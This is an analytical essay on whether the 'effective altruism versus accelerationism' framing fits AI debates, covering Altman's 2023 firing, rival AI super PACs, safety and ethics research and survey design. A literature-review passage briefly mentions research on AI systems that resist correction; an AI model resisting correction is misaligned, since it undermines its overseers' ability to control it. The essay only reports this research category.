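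Other early signs pointed to a fight over safety. The day after the firing, Sutskever suggested to staff that it had been necessary to ensure that OpenAI built AGI "that benefits all of humanity", and some concluded that the board thought the company was moving too fast. Sutskever was reportedly furious about OpenAI's release of GPTs, customised chatbots that Platformer described as a step towards AI agents. An explanation based on EA was therefore a reasonable guess that weekend, and a version of it is still in AFP's guide, which attributes the "in-house coup" to "safety-focused colleagues".

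But two of the six directors could not remove anybody on their own. A majority needed four votes. With Altman and Brockman on the other side, Sutskever and D'Angelo both had to agree, and Platformer linked neither of them to EA.

In the announcement OpenAI (2023) published that day, the board said Altman "was not consistently candid" with the directors. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told employees that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices. Emmett Shear, whom the board made interim chief executive that weekend, wrote that the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Platformer's writer thought this "didn't add up", because the explanations left no reason that seemed serious enough to justify the firing.

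In December a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, rather than from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the old board's statement had given its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

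OpenAI had reasons to welcome these findings. It had already rehired Altman, and a company that sells AI would rather have a dispute be about management than about safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders can't check the evidence behind them.

Toner, whom OpenAI had pushed off the board, had no reason to help the company, but she agreed with it on the main point. In a May 2024 podcast interview reported by Fortune (2024), she disputed speculation that a technical advance had frightened the directors. She blamed Altman, who she said had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety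 processes. Toner has an interest in this account, since a director accused of acting on ideology would prefer to have been responding to dishonesty, but she and the company still gave the same kind of reason from opposite sides of the dispute.

Sutskever gave much of the detail on 1 October 2025, when lawyers in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI questioned him under oath. He had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After he raised his concerns with the independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of consistently lying, undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

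The deposition also shows that some of the evidence was thin. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her stories with several of the people involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

More of the people involved gave evidence when Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). McCauley cited resistance to oversight, lies and the worries of senior staff, and described a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).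 Toner said there was "no one single cause", only a pattern involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026) also reports Altman's reply. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, so the verdict does not settle whether the board was right about Altman.

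The complaints fall into several kinds:

| Complaint about Altman | Who made it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| He set executives against one another and told them conflicting things | Sutskever and Murati | Management |
| He did not tell the board about the launch of ChatGPT in advance | Toner | Candour about a product |
| He did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Toner | Candour about a financial interest |
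| He gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes | Toner | Candour about safety |
| He misreported a colleague's opinion on a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a new model | Sutskever, relying on Murati | Candour about safety |

*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, an article from May 2026, adds that the deployment of GPT-4 in India was one of the board's red flags. That comes closest to a complaint about safety itself. In the other complaints, the directors felt they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety. This would explain how WilmerHale could rule out concerns about product safety even though safety reviews come up repeatedly in the testimony. The directors could object to misleading reports about how OpenAI had tested a model without believing that the model was dangerous.

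Beliefs about AI probably did affect how much the dishonesty mattered to them. McCauley testified that the board was losing confidence in its oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A director who expects a company to build one of the most dangerous technologies in history has more reason to insist on truthful reports than a director of a shoe manufacturer. But ordinary principles of governance also give directors reason to insist on honesty. David Schizer, a former law school dean, told the jury that a non-profit's board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and misled others about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was an expert witness for Musk, charged $1,500 an hour and had to assume that the allegations were true, but his point about the purpose of a board does not depend on those facts or on effective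 altruism.

Sutskever's deposition contains the strongest evidence for the rival-movements explanation. He said that on the Saturday after the firing the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy about it". The other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all as he remembered it, though he didn't know whether she or Anthropic had approached the other first. Practical obstacles soon ended the talks. He also recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. Directors who simply wanted a more truthful chief executive for the same business would not have responded in these ways. But these responses concern what the board was willing to do after the firing, and the rest of the testimony is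 a better guide to why it fired Altman.

Sutskever's testimony also counts against the idea of a united safety camp. He considered Toner's paper praising Anthropic "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board, although journalists had presented him as her ally.

On balance, distrust of Altman explains the firing much better than membership of EA does, though worries about advanced AI made that distrust more urgent. E/acc adds almost nothing to the explanation, because a chief executive without accelerationist beliefs, even a cautious one, could have provoked every complaint in the table.

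Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that after the firing she worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. OpenAI later dissolved both her team and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. The firing may therefore have mattered a good deal for safety, even though a dispute about safety did not cause it.

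### Two networks of super PACs

The framing fits the elections better. In August 2025 a group of investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz were backing it. It planned to spend $100 million helping AI-friendly politicians in both parties and opposing those it saw as holding the industry back. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that its main aims are light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

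The idea for this kind of campaign came from outside both movements. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces it to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake built up an enormous fund and used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation it opposed and to reward friendly candidates from both parties.

The committee Leading the Future told NOTUS that it and its affiliates, including non-profit groups, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. It reported $50.8 million in its filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Pledges and gifts to the non-profits may account for the difference, but only the smaller figure comes with a public record of donors.

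Four people supplied 99% of the money in that record. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $75.5 million in donations up to 31 March 2026. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each.

The network then spent more slowly than many had expected. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the network had $31.5 million left at the end of June, after moving $20 million to two affiliated committees. It finished the election with just over $20 million. Stan puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, using a tracker run by Molly White, the critic who called the two-camp framing a trap.

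The two networks fought hardest over the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of advanced AI. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of FEC records gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. A reporter would have been right to describe this race as a contest between two AI camps, because each side had money, a candidate to support or defeat, and a law to argue about.

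The result was harder to describe as a contest between the two camps. Leading the Future opposed Bores, who came second to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and did not share the group's views. In the general election the group spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. Altman, whose company's president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

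Some donors fit the movements better than others. Andreessen fits e/acc about as well as any donor could, since he has used the label and named the movement's founder a patron saint. Horowitz is his partner in a firm that invests in AI. Brockman runs a company that began as a non-profit devoted to safe AGI, and OpenAI's business interests are enough to explain his gift. Meta, which also favours lighter rules, stayed out of the network and paid for its own committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker from June 2026, lists $65 million in two Meta committees that were not yet active.

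On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, according to Sledge. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that the money did not go towards elections, so the whole gift should not be counted as campaign spending. The tracker puts the gift at $20 million and reports that the same non-profit received another $30 million from undisclosed sources. Some of the undisclosed money may have come from effective altruists, but the public cannot tell.

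The networks' aims are also much closer together than the movements' ideas. Leading the Future wants one set of national rules, whereas the founders of e/acc doubted that regulators could write good ones. Public First wants safeguards on an industry that includes its best-known backer, which is far less than the worldwide shutdown Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for. A voter could support both a single set of national rules and strict safeguards within it.

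Commercial rivalry could also explain much of the same behaviour. The president of OpenAI helped fund one network, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic helped fund the other. Investors in many small AI companies could also expect to lose money from rules that large companies can more easily afford. Most of these donors stand to profit from the policies they believe in, so a list of donations can't show which motive led them to give. Anthropic is a partial exception because stronger safeguards would cost it something too, though its critics say the safeguards would cost smaller rivals more.

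### Effective altruism's ties to AI safety

Even as an insult, "effective altruist" has some basis in fact. People whom the movement trained or employed have taken influential jobs, and some of its money went to OpenAI, which received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). The same funder gave Yudkowsky's institute about half as much between 2016 and 2020. EA money thus helped both a company racing to build AGI and a group that came to want AGI banned, which is hard to explain if the movement has a single policy on how fast AI should be developed.

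Platformer credits effective altruists with funding research into the long-term consequences of AI when few others would. Early money can have a lasting effect on a small field, because it determines which questions people can make a living studying. But it can't easily give funders control of a large company. The $30 million OpenAI received from Open Philanthropy was equal to 0.3% of the $10 billion that Microsoft invested in 2023.

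Anthropic has closer links to EA. Scribner reports that Time magazine found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders, although neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, where Toner once worked. In Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked him about several of these connections, then about Toner's article and its praise for Anthropic. The questions are a reasonable way to suggest a motive, but a marriage, a past job and a grant are different kinds of tie, and none of them establishes what somebody believes, since a person can work for an EA-funded organisation and still reject longtermism.

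In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues try to describe the links more systematically. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into an "epistemic community", a network whose members share ideas about which problems matter and what counts as good evidence. They examine four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

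These activities reinforce one another. A student might read a forum post that forecasts dangerous AI within a decade, ask a careers adviser how to help, win a prize for an essay on the problem and find a research job. People on the same forum could later cite the student's work as a reason to take the forecast seriously. Ahmed and colleagues add that members have since moved into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives their ideas influence well beyond the original group.

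This is good evidence that EA helped build AI safety as a field, and a reason for journalists to report the connection when it bears on a story. It is weaker evidence about how much of the field belongs to EA now. Ahmed and colleagues studied the core sites of one community, so they were likely to find a community there. Such a study would miss a researcher who works on preventing accidents with medical AI and has never visited an EA forum. Counting self-described effective altruists would not solve the problem either, since some organisations have moved away from the label.

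### An unequal pair

E/acc has nothing comparable to this network:

| | Effective altruism | Effective accelerationism |
|---|---|---|
| Age | First organisation in 2009, name chosen in 2011 | First recorded in May 2022 |
| Size | Between 4,700 and 10,000 people, by a 2019 estimate | No reliable count; "several dozen" prominent sympathisers in late 2023, according to Forbes |
| Money | Professional grantmakers, with large grants to AI organisations since at least 2016 | No known grantmaker of its own, but some very rich sympathisers |
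| Institutions | Charities, career advisers, local groups and a central organisation | Social media accounts, a newsletter, audio chats and a few gatherings |
| Research | Pays for technical and policy research on AI risk, and draws on academic philosophy | Essays, posts and a manifesto |

The sizes of the two movements are hard to compare. The estimate of EA's size is seven years old, and nobody seems to have made a serious one for e/acc. Putting "e/acc" in a social media profile is also a much smaller commitment than giving away a tenth of one's income, so even accurate headcounts would measure different things.

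Journalists can fairly report a conflict between groups of unequal size. A newspaper can write about a dispute between a large union and a small employer without implying that they are the same size. But coverage that gives readers only the names can mislead them, because "EA against e/acc" sounds like two matching movements.

A reader who took the two movements for a matching pair would overestimate e/acc as a movement but underestimate the companies and investors on its side that stand to gain from faster development. Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future $50 million in less than a year, more than Open Philanthropy's grants to OpenAI and Yudkowsky's institute combined, though Open Philanthropy has made many other grants. The wider AI industry has more money still. OpenAI was worth $852 billion during the 2026 trial, and its investors might dislike restrictions for financial reasons,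 whether or not they accept e/acc's ideas about thermodynamics.

The safety side has changed in a similar way. When Open Philanthropy was its most visible funder, describing that side as a philanthropic movement was fairly natural. In 2026 the best-known funder of Public First was Anthropic, a company preparing to sell its shares to the public. Calling Public First's supporters effective altruists and its opponents accelerationists presents a dispute involving large commercial interests as one between two philosophies.

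More accurate names need not be longer. Readers learn more about the New York primary from "OpenAI's president and two venture capitalists against a group backed by Anthropic" than from the names of two movements, and the description still presents the primary as a contest. For the firing, "a board that no longer trusted its chief executive" is shorter than most explanations journalists gave in 2023. The pairing of EA and e/acc best fits the online argument of 2022 and 2023, when e/acc's founders chose effective altruists as their opponents and many participants used the labels for themselves.

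## Which research and which positions does the framing leave out?

Many people with a stake in AI belonged to neither side in the fights over OpenAI and the New York primary. An engineer who tests driverless cars may never have heard of either movement, and a screenwriter who fears that a studio will replace her may not much care when AGI arrives. Critics of the two-camp framing complain that EA and e/acc agree on too much to represent opposite ends of the debate, and that a spectrum between them has no place for people outside both movements.

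### What the two movements share

The first complaint builds on Molly White's point that both movements assume AGI is close. She writes in Citation Needed that this assumption crowds out subjects such as "ghost labor" (the hidden, often badly paid work behind AI systems) and the erosion of artists' rights. She adds that this is convenient for people who profit from AI, because people thinking about extinction or a cure for every disease are not asking who labelled the training data.

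Effective altruists and accelerationists may both expect AGI because it is in fact coming, and progress since 2023 has made that more plausible than it was when White wrote. Even so, a reporter who quotes one of each presents the arrival of AGI as settled and only its consequences as open to debate.

Émile Torres takes the argument further in Truthdig, asking readers to picture a map of ideologies five feet square. EA and e/acc would be about an inch apart on it, and AI ethics about three feet from both. Torres and Timnit Gebru call the family of ideologies that includes EA "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are, roughly, beliefs that people should use technology to enhance themselves, that our descendants should become new kinds of minds and settle space, and that machines will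 soon surpass us. The other three are the rationality and EA communities and the longtermist ethics described earlier.

Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents her 2024 paper with Torres in *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society excerpts, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific job, but cannot properly test something as undefined as AGI for safety. They trace the ideals behind AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century, and say that many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes persist.

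Torres had already written about the "common origins" of boosters and doomers in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, before most reporters had heard of e/acc. The later article adds e/acc by comparing what the movements want, and Torres calls their quarrel a "family dispute". William MacAskill has written that if people's lives are good enough, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good, and the founders of e/acc want humanity to spread to other stars. Both sides fear technological stagnation, and both can accept non-biological successors to humanity as long as they are conscious. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, has said that the two movements "align on quite a few things". They still disagree about risk and regulation, and Verdon wants to maximise energy use while longtermists want to maximise moral value.

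In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for a magazine with links to EA, Brennan grants that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen share some assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares this to a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats and noticing that both believe in elections. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all, when an effective altruist can worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Brennan also thinks that Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts, because somebody who believes AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their moral philosophy.

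Brennan makes a good objection to treating TESCREAL as a single ideology. The claim about eugenics has a separate weakness, since the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. Neither objection refutes the narrower point that the best-known opponents in this debate share a view of the future that many other people reject.

A reporter can reasonably group people by the policies they want or by their worldview, but the two methods produce different camps. Torres, for example, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, according to Brennan. That puts Torres next to Yudkowsky on how fast AI should develop, but three feet away from him on Torres's map of ideas.

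### Safety, ethics and the "schism"

When journalists include AI ethics, they often set it against AI safety. Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, objected to this in a July 2023 post excerpted by OODA Loop. Two journalists had asked her about the apparent "schism" between people who fear that AI will go rogue and people who study the harm it is doing now. Bender replied that the word implies the two groups were once one, and that using it here is ahistorical. She was objecting to how journalists frame safety and ethics, not EA and e/acc.

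Studies of published research support her account of the history, but they also show a real gap between safety and ethics research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to classify the papers and their authors, then mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a group. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics, so a few people changing jobs could cut much of the contact between the fields. Yet 51% of these authors were classified as mixed because their papers contained keywords from both fields, so many researchers would be hard to assign to either side.

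Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 AI ethics papers with 1,780 AI safety papers. They used software to represent the meaning of each title and abstract as a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were using cosine similarity. The two fields have become more alike over the years, with safety papers moving towards ethics more than the reverse. If the gap between them were a schism, they would have grown apart. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound the same, which could account for some of the recent convergence.

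One of the two studies also sorted the papers by the risks discussed in their titles and abstracts. Ethics papers most often discussed discrimination, such as bias in automated decisions, while safety papers most often discussed badly designed or badly evaluated systems. Several problems appeared in both fields, including unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and the difficulty of explaining what a model does. On this last problem, an ethicist might ask whether a person refused a loan can understand the reason and challenge it, while a safety researcher might ask whether engineers can see enough of a model's workings to monitor it.

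### Nine questions instead of one

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) also criticise the framing of safety against ethics, which they say omits many groups, including e/acc. They list nine issues on which people disagree.

Three of the issues are about what AI can do: whether it will soon be able to do most of the economically useful work that people do now, whether anyone can measure "intelligence" as a quantity, and whether generative AI was a big step forward in what machines can do. The question about measurement matters because the claim that a machine will be "smarter than humans" assumes that intelligence comes in amounts.

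Another four are about power: whether its concentration in AI companies is undemocratic, how much control individuals should have over AI systems, whether freely available models will pose a significant risk, and whether companies benefit when people talk about extinction. Bristow and colleagues think that companies do benefit from talk of extinction. Such talk makes their products sound powerful, attracts staff and investors, and may encourage rules that burden smaller rivals. Companies could benefit in these ways even if the warnings are correct.

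The remaining two disagreements are about whether anyone can control how AI develops. Some people think societies choose how a technology develops, while others think competition fixes its path in advance. People also disagree about whether there is a global race to build the most advanced AI, and what follows if there is. Someone who thinks nobody can stop the race may fear extinction and still want their own country to win.

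If each of the nine questions were yes-or-no, there would be 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers, and two camps would cover two of them. Far fewer than 512 are likely to be common, because some answers go together. Bristow and colleagues accept that answers may correlate with the divide between safety and ethics, but they do not measure how strongly. Surveys would be needed to find out how many people hold each of the positions their list makes possible.

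Alliances also change with the question. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. LeCun was confident that engineers could make advanced AI safe. Mitchell doubted that such systems were close and thought more immediate problems, such as disinformation, mattered more. If the motion had been that governments regulate AI too little, Mitchell might well have argued on Bengio's side.

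### Research and traditions outside both movements

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is one of the best-known experiments in AI ethics. It tested how accurately three companies' face-analysis software identified the gender of members of parliament in 1,270 photographs. The software was wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. This finding does not depend on when AGI arrives, and slowing or speeding up development would not correct the error unless somebody also changed the data and tested the result.

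Safety engineering is easier to overlook, because journalists often use "AI safety" to mean work on extinction. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) checked this usage against the research literature. They searched two academic databases for papers that combined AI terms with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers to find more. Of 2,783 papers, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with "noise and outliers", such as a blurred picture or mislabelled training data that makes a system fail. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", covered machines that resist correction, and included the few papers directly about existential risk.

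The review concludes that AI safety is largely an extension of the work that made aircraft, medicines and power stations safer. Its evidence supports this for peer-reviewed research up to 1 November 2023, when the search ended. But it left out online forums and most preprints, where people who worry about extinction publish much of their work, and its search for "robust" will find many papers about ordinary accuracy. It also excluded papers about a single application, which probably had the opposite effect, because much traditional safety engineering is about single applications. The review did not record which authors had ties to EA, so it cannot show what share of safety research is independent of the movement.

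The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that White says both movements share. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their large effects. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building a product with it and changing an organisation so that people can use the product well. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar lag in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

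Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to oppose the view of AI as exceptional, not to suggest that it is unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but that it would not have signalled this opposition. AI's abilities have grown very quickly since April 2025, so their thesis now depends heavily on adoption remaining slow.

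The thesis is also stronger on jobs than on misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson contrasted it with the views of both boosters and doomers in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, Thompson accepted what they said about jobs but thought that dangerous capabilities could justify extraordinary government action. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They propose "resilience", which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on governments to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands. They argue that attempts to contain AI would soon fail, because the core techniques are well known and no physical ingredient is as hard to obtain as enriched uranium. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship,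 takes them to mean that new AI safety laws would be premature.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is even harder to place between slow and fast. On 27 November 2023, ten days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Buterin proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" stands chiefly for "defensive". He shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for most technology but takes seriously the possibility that AI could end humanity. He therefore wants to speed up inventions that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, better air filtration and secure software, but is much warier of rushing towards superintelligence.

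Trade unions tend to ask who decides how an employer uses AI and who gains from it. The Writers Guild of America, which represents screenwriters, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over these questions. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios cannot treat AI as a writer or require writers to use it, but writers may use it if the studio agrees. The union bargained over control and pay and did not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

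Religious critics often start from what a person is. In *Antiqua et Nova*, a note issued in January 2025, two Vatican departments argue that human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body and relationships, and that a person's worth does not depend on what they can do. They apply this view to work, education and autonomous weapons. Bender and Yudkowsky could each agree with parts of the note, though neither would start from its account of the person.

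Some national security thinkers want AI to advance quickly, but with a large role for the state. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for much more public spending on AI research to stay ahead of China, and for tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. Accelerationists who trust free markets might support the aim but object to most of these methods.

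Most of these examples are still American or European. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's 2023 book *Imagining AI* collects accounts of how people elsewhere think about intelligent machines. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024 in which shortages of computing power, skills and local data are major concerns. A government facing these shortages may care less about whether laboratories in California speed up or slow down than about whether its citizens will have any say over the systems they use.

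### Six actors and four questions

Placing people on a single line from EA to e/acc implies that those who take the cautious side on one policy question should take it on others too. Someone at the cautious end would support restricting open weights (the files that let anyone download and run a model), limiting chip exports and making companies pay for the harm their systems cause, and would oppose federal laws that override state AI laws. Someone at the fast end would take the opposite view on each.

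The table compares this with what six actors said or proposed in 2025 and 2026. A dash means the statements used did not address the question.

| Actor | Federal override of state AI laws | Open model weights | Chip exports to China | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Against a ten-year ban on state laws, but open to override by a federal transparency standard | Calls the issue a "red herring" | For strict controls | — |
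| OpenAI | For, at least for laws on the security of advanced models | Released two open-weight models | For controls | Wants some protection from it |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | For | For | Against controls | — |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | Against | Would ban imports of Chinese AI, which could include open models | Would ban exports of AI technology | For, through a law that lets people sue developers |
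| Kapoor and Narayanan | — | Against trying to stop models spreading | A "modest intervention", but weak at stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities | — |
| Vitalik Buterin | — | For open technology in general | No view on exports, but wants a way to cut computing power worldwide in an emergency | For, especially on users |

Amodei wrote about chips in a January 2025 essay and about state laws in The New York Times that June, and he discussed open models in an interview that summer. OpenAI gave its views on state laws, chips and liability in a March 2025 submission to the White House, and released its open models in August. Huang's views come from public remarks in Taipei, Beijing and Washington during 2025. Hawley introduced a bill on Chinese AI in January 2025, and he and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced one on liability that September. Buterin's views come mainly from a January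 2025 follow-up to the d/acc essay.

Huang took the fast position on all three questions he addressed, though he also runs the company that sells the chips. OpenAI, by contrast, took the fast position on state laws and liability but the cautious one on chips, although Altman said in August 2025 that he doubted export controls would work. A reporter could call OpenAI accelerationist or safety-minded, depending on which of these policies was in the news.

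Hawley poses a different problem. His answers look consistently cautious, so a line running from effective altruists to accelerationists would place him near the effective altruists, but he is a conservative who talks mostly about children, workers and competition with China. The line would describe his votes fairly well but mislead readers about his reasons, which matter when circumstances change. If somebody developed a convincing way to keep superhuman AI under control, a longtermist might worry less, while Hawley would still want parents to be able to sue a chatbot company.

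Amodei's view of state laws depends on what would replace them. Kapoor and Narayanan would let models spread, as an accelerationist would, but they also say that reasonable people can disagree about export controls. Buterin's views are the hardest to place on a single line between the two camps, because he favours open technology but also wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI becomes dangerous enough.

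Six actors picked for their variety cannot show how common such combinations are. Most of the statements are from 2025, and some of the actors may have changed their minds since. But the six include the heads of two of the industry's most important companies and a senator who writes bills about it, so a journalist could not safely dismiss them as obscure exceptions.

### Every short report must simplify

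An editor could rightly reply that a 600-word article has no room for nine issues and seven ideologies. The critics simplify too. Torres puts EA and e/acc an inch apart on a map, but nobody has measured that distance. White treats both as versions of the same techno-utopianism and contrasts them with the experts she trusts, which is close to a two-camp framing of her own. A reader who wants to know why people are arguing about AI may learn more from a rough division into two than from a list of a dozen groups that doesn't show which ones matter.

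A single article can reasonably leave out some research and positions, but leaving out the same ones every time is harder to justify. A story about chip exports, for example, doesn't need to quote a theologian. But if reporters frame every story about AI around EA and e/acc, regular readers will rarely hear from ethicists, union negotiators or safety engineers, even in stories about those people's work.

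The limit is not always as tight as the reply suggests, since NPR's 2026 guide included more than two sides. A reporter with room for only two people can still choose them to suit the question. Hawley and Huang, for example, disagree about as sharply as anyone on whether Congress should override state AI laws. An article quoting them would be no longer than one about effective altruists and accelerationists, and it could use the space to explain what each man thinks would happen without the state laws.

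## Do researchers and the public divide into two camps?

Surveys of AI researchers and of the public give the two-camp framing little support. The best evidence for it is that researchers who think people will be able to control AI also tend to want it sooner. But many respondents hold both hopes and fears that the framing assigns to opposite sides. These surveys can't show how opinion is divided among the few people who run AI companies or write AI laws, because such people would make up a tiny part of any sample.

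### What two camps would look like in a survey

Suppose 100 researchers rate their worry about AI from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Here are three invented sets of answers, each with an average of exactly 3:

| Number choosing each score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks | 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Even spread | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One peak | 5 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 5 |

A reporter who saw only the average would call all three groups moderately worried, though only the first is split into two camps. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, is more informative. It is 1.84 for the two peaks, 1.41 for the even spread and 0.89 for the single peak. It can still miss mild divisions, because if half a group chose 2 and half chose 4, the standard deviation would be only 1.

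Self-selection can also create two peaks where none exist, if people with strong opinions are the most likely to answer a survey email. For example, suppose 1,000 researchers are spread evenly, with 200 at each score from 1 to 5. If 20% reply at scores 1 and 5, 10% at scores 2 and 4, and 5% at score 3, the survey receives 40, 20, 10, 20 and 40 replies. If only the worried researchers replied more often, the average score would rise instead. Most researchers ignore these emails, so either distortion is possible in a real survey.

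Finally, beliefs can be correlated without people dividing into distinct groups. For example, taller people tend to be heavier, but people don't divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

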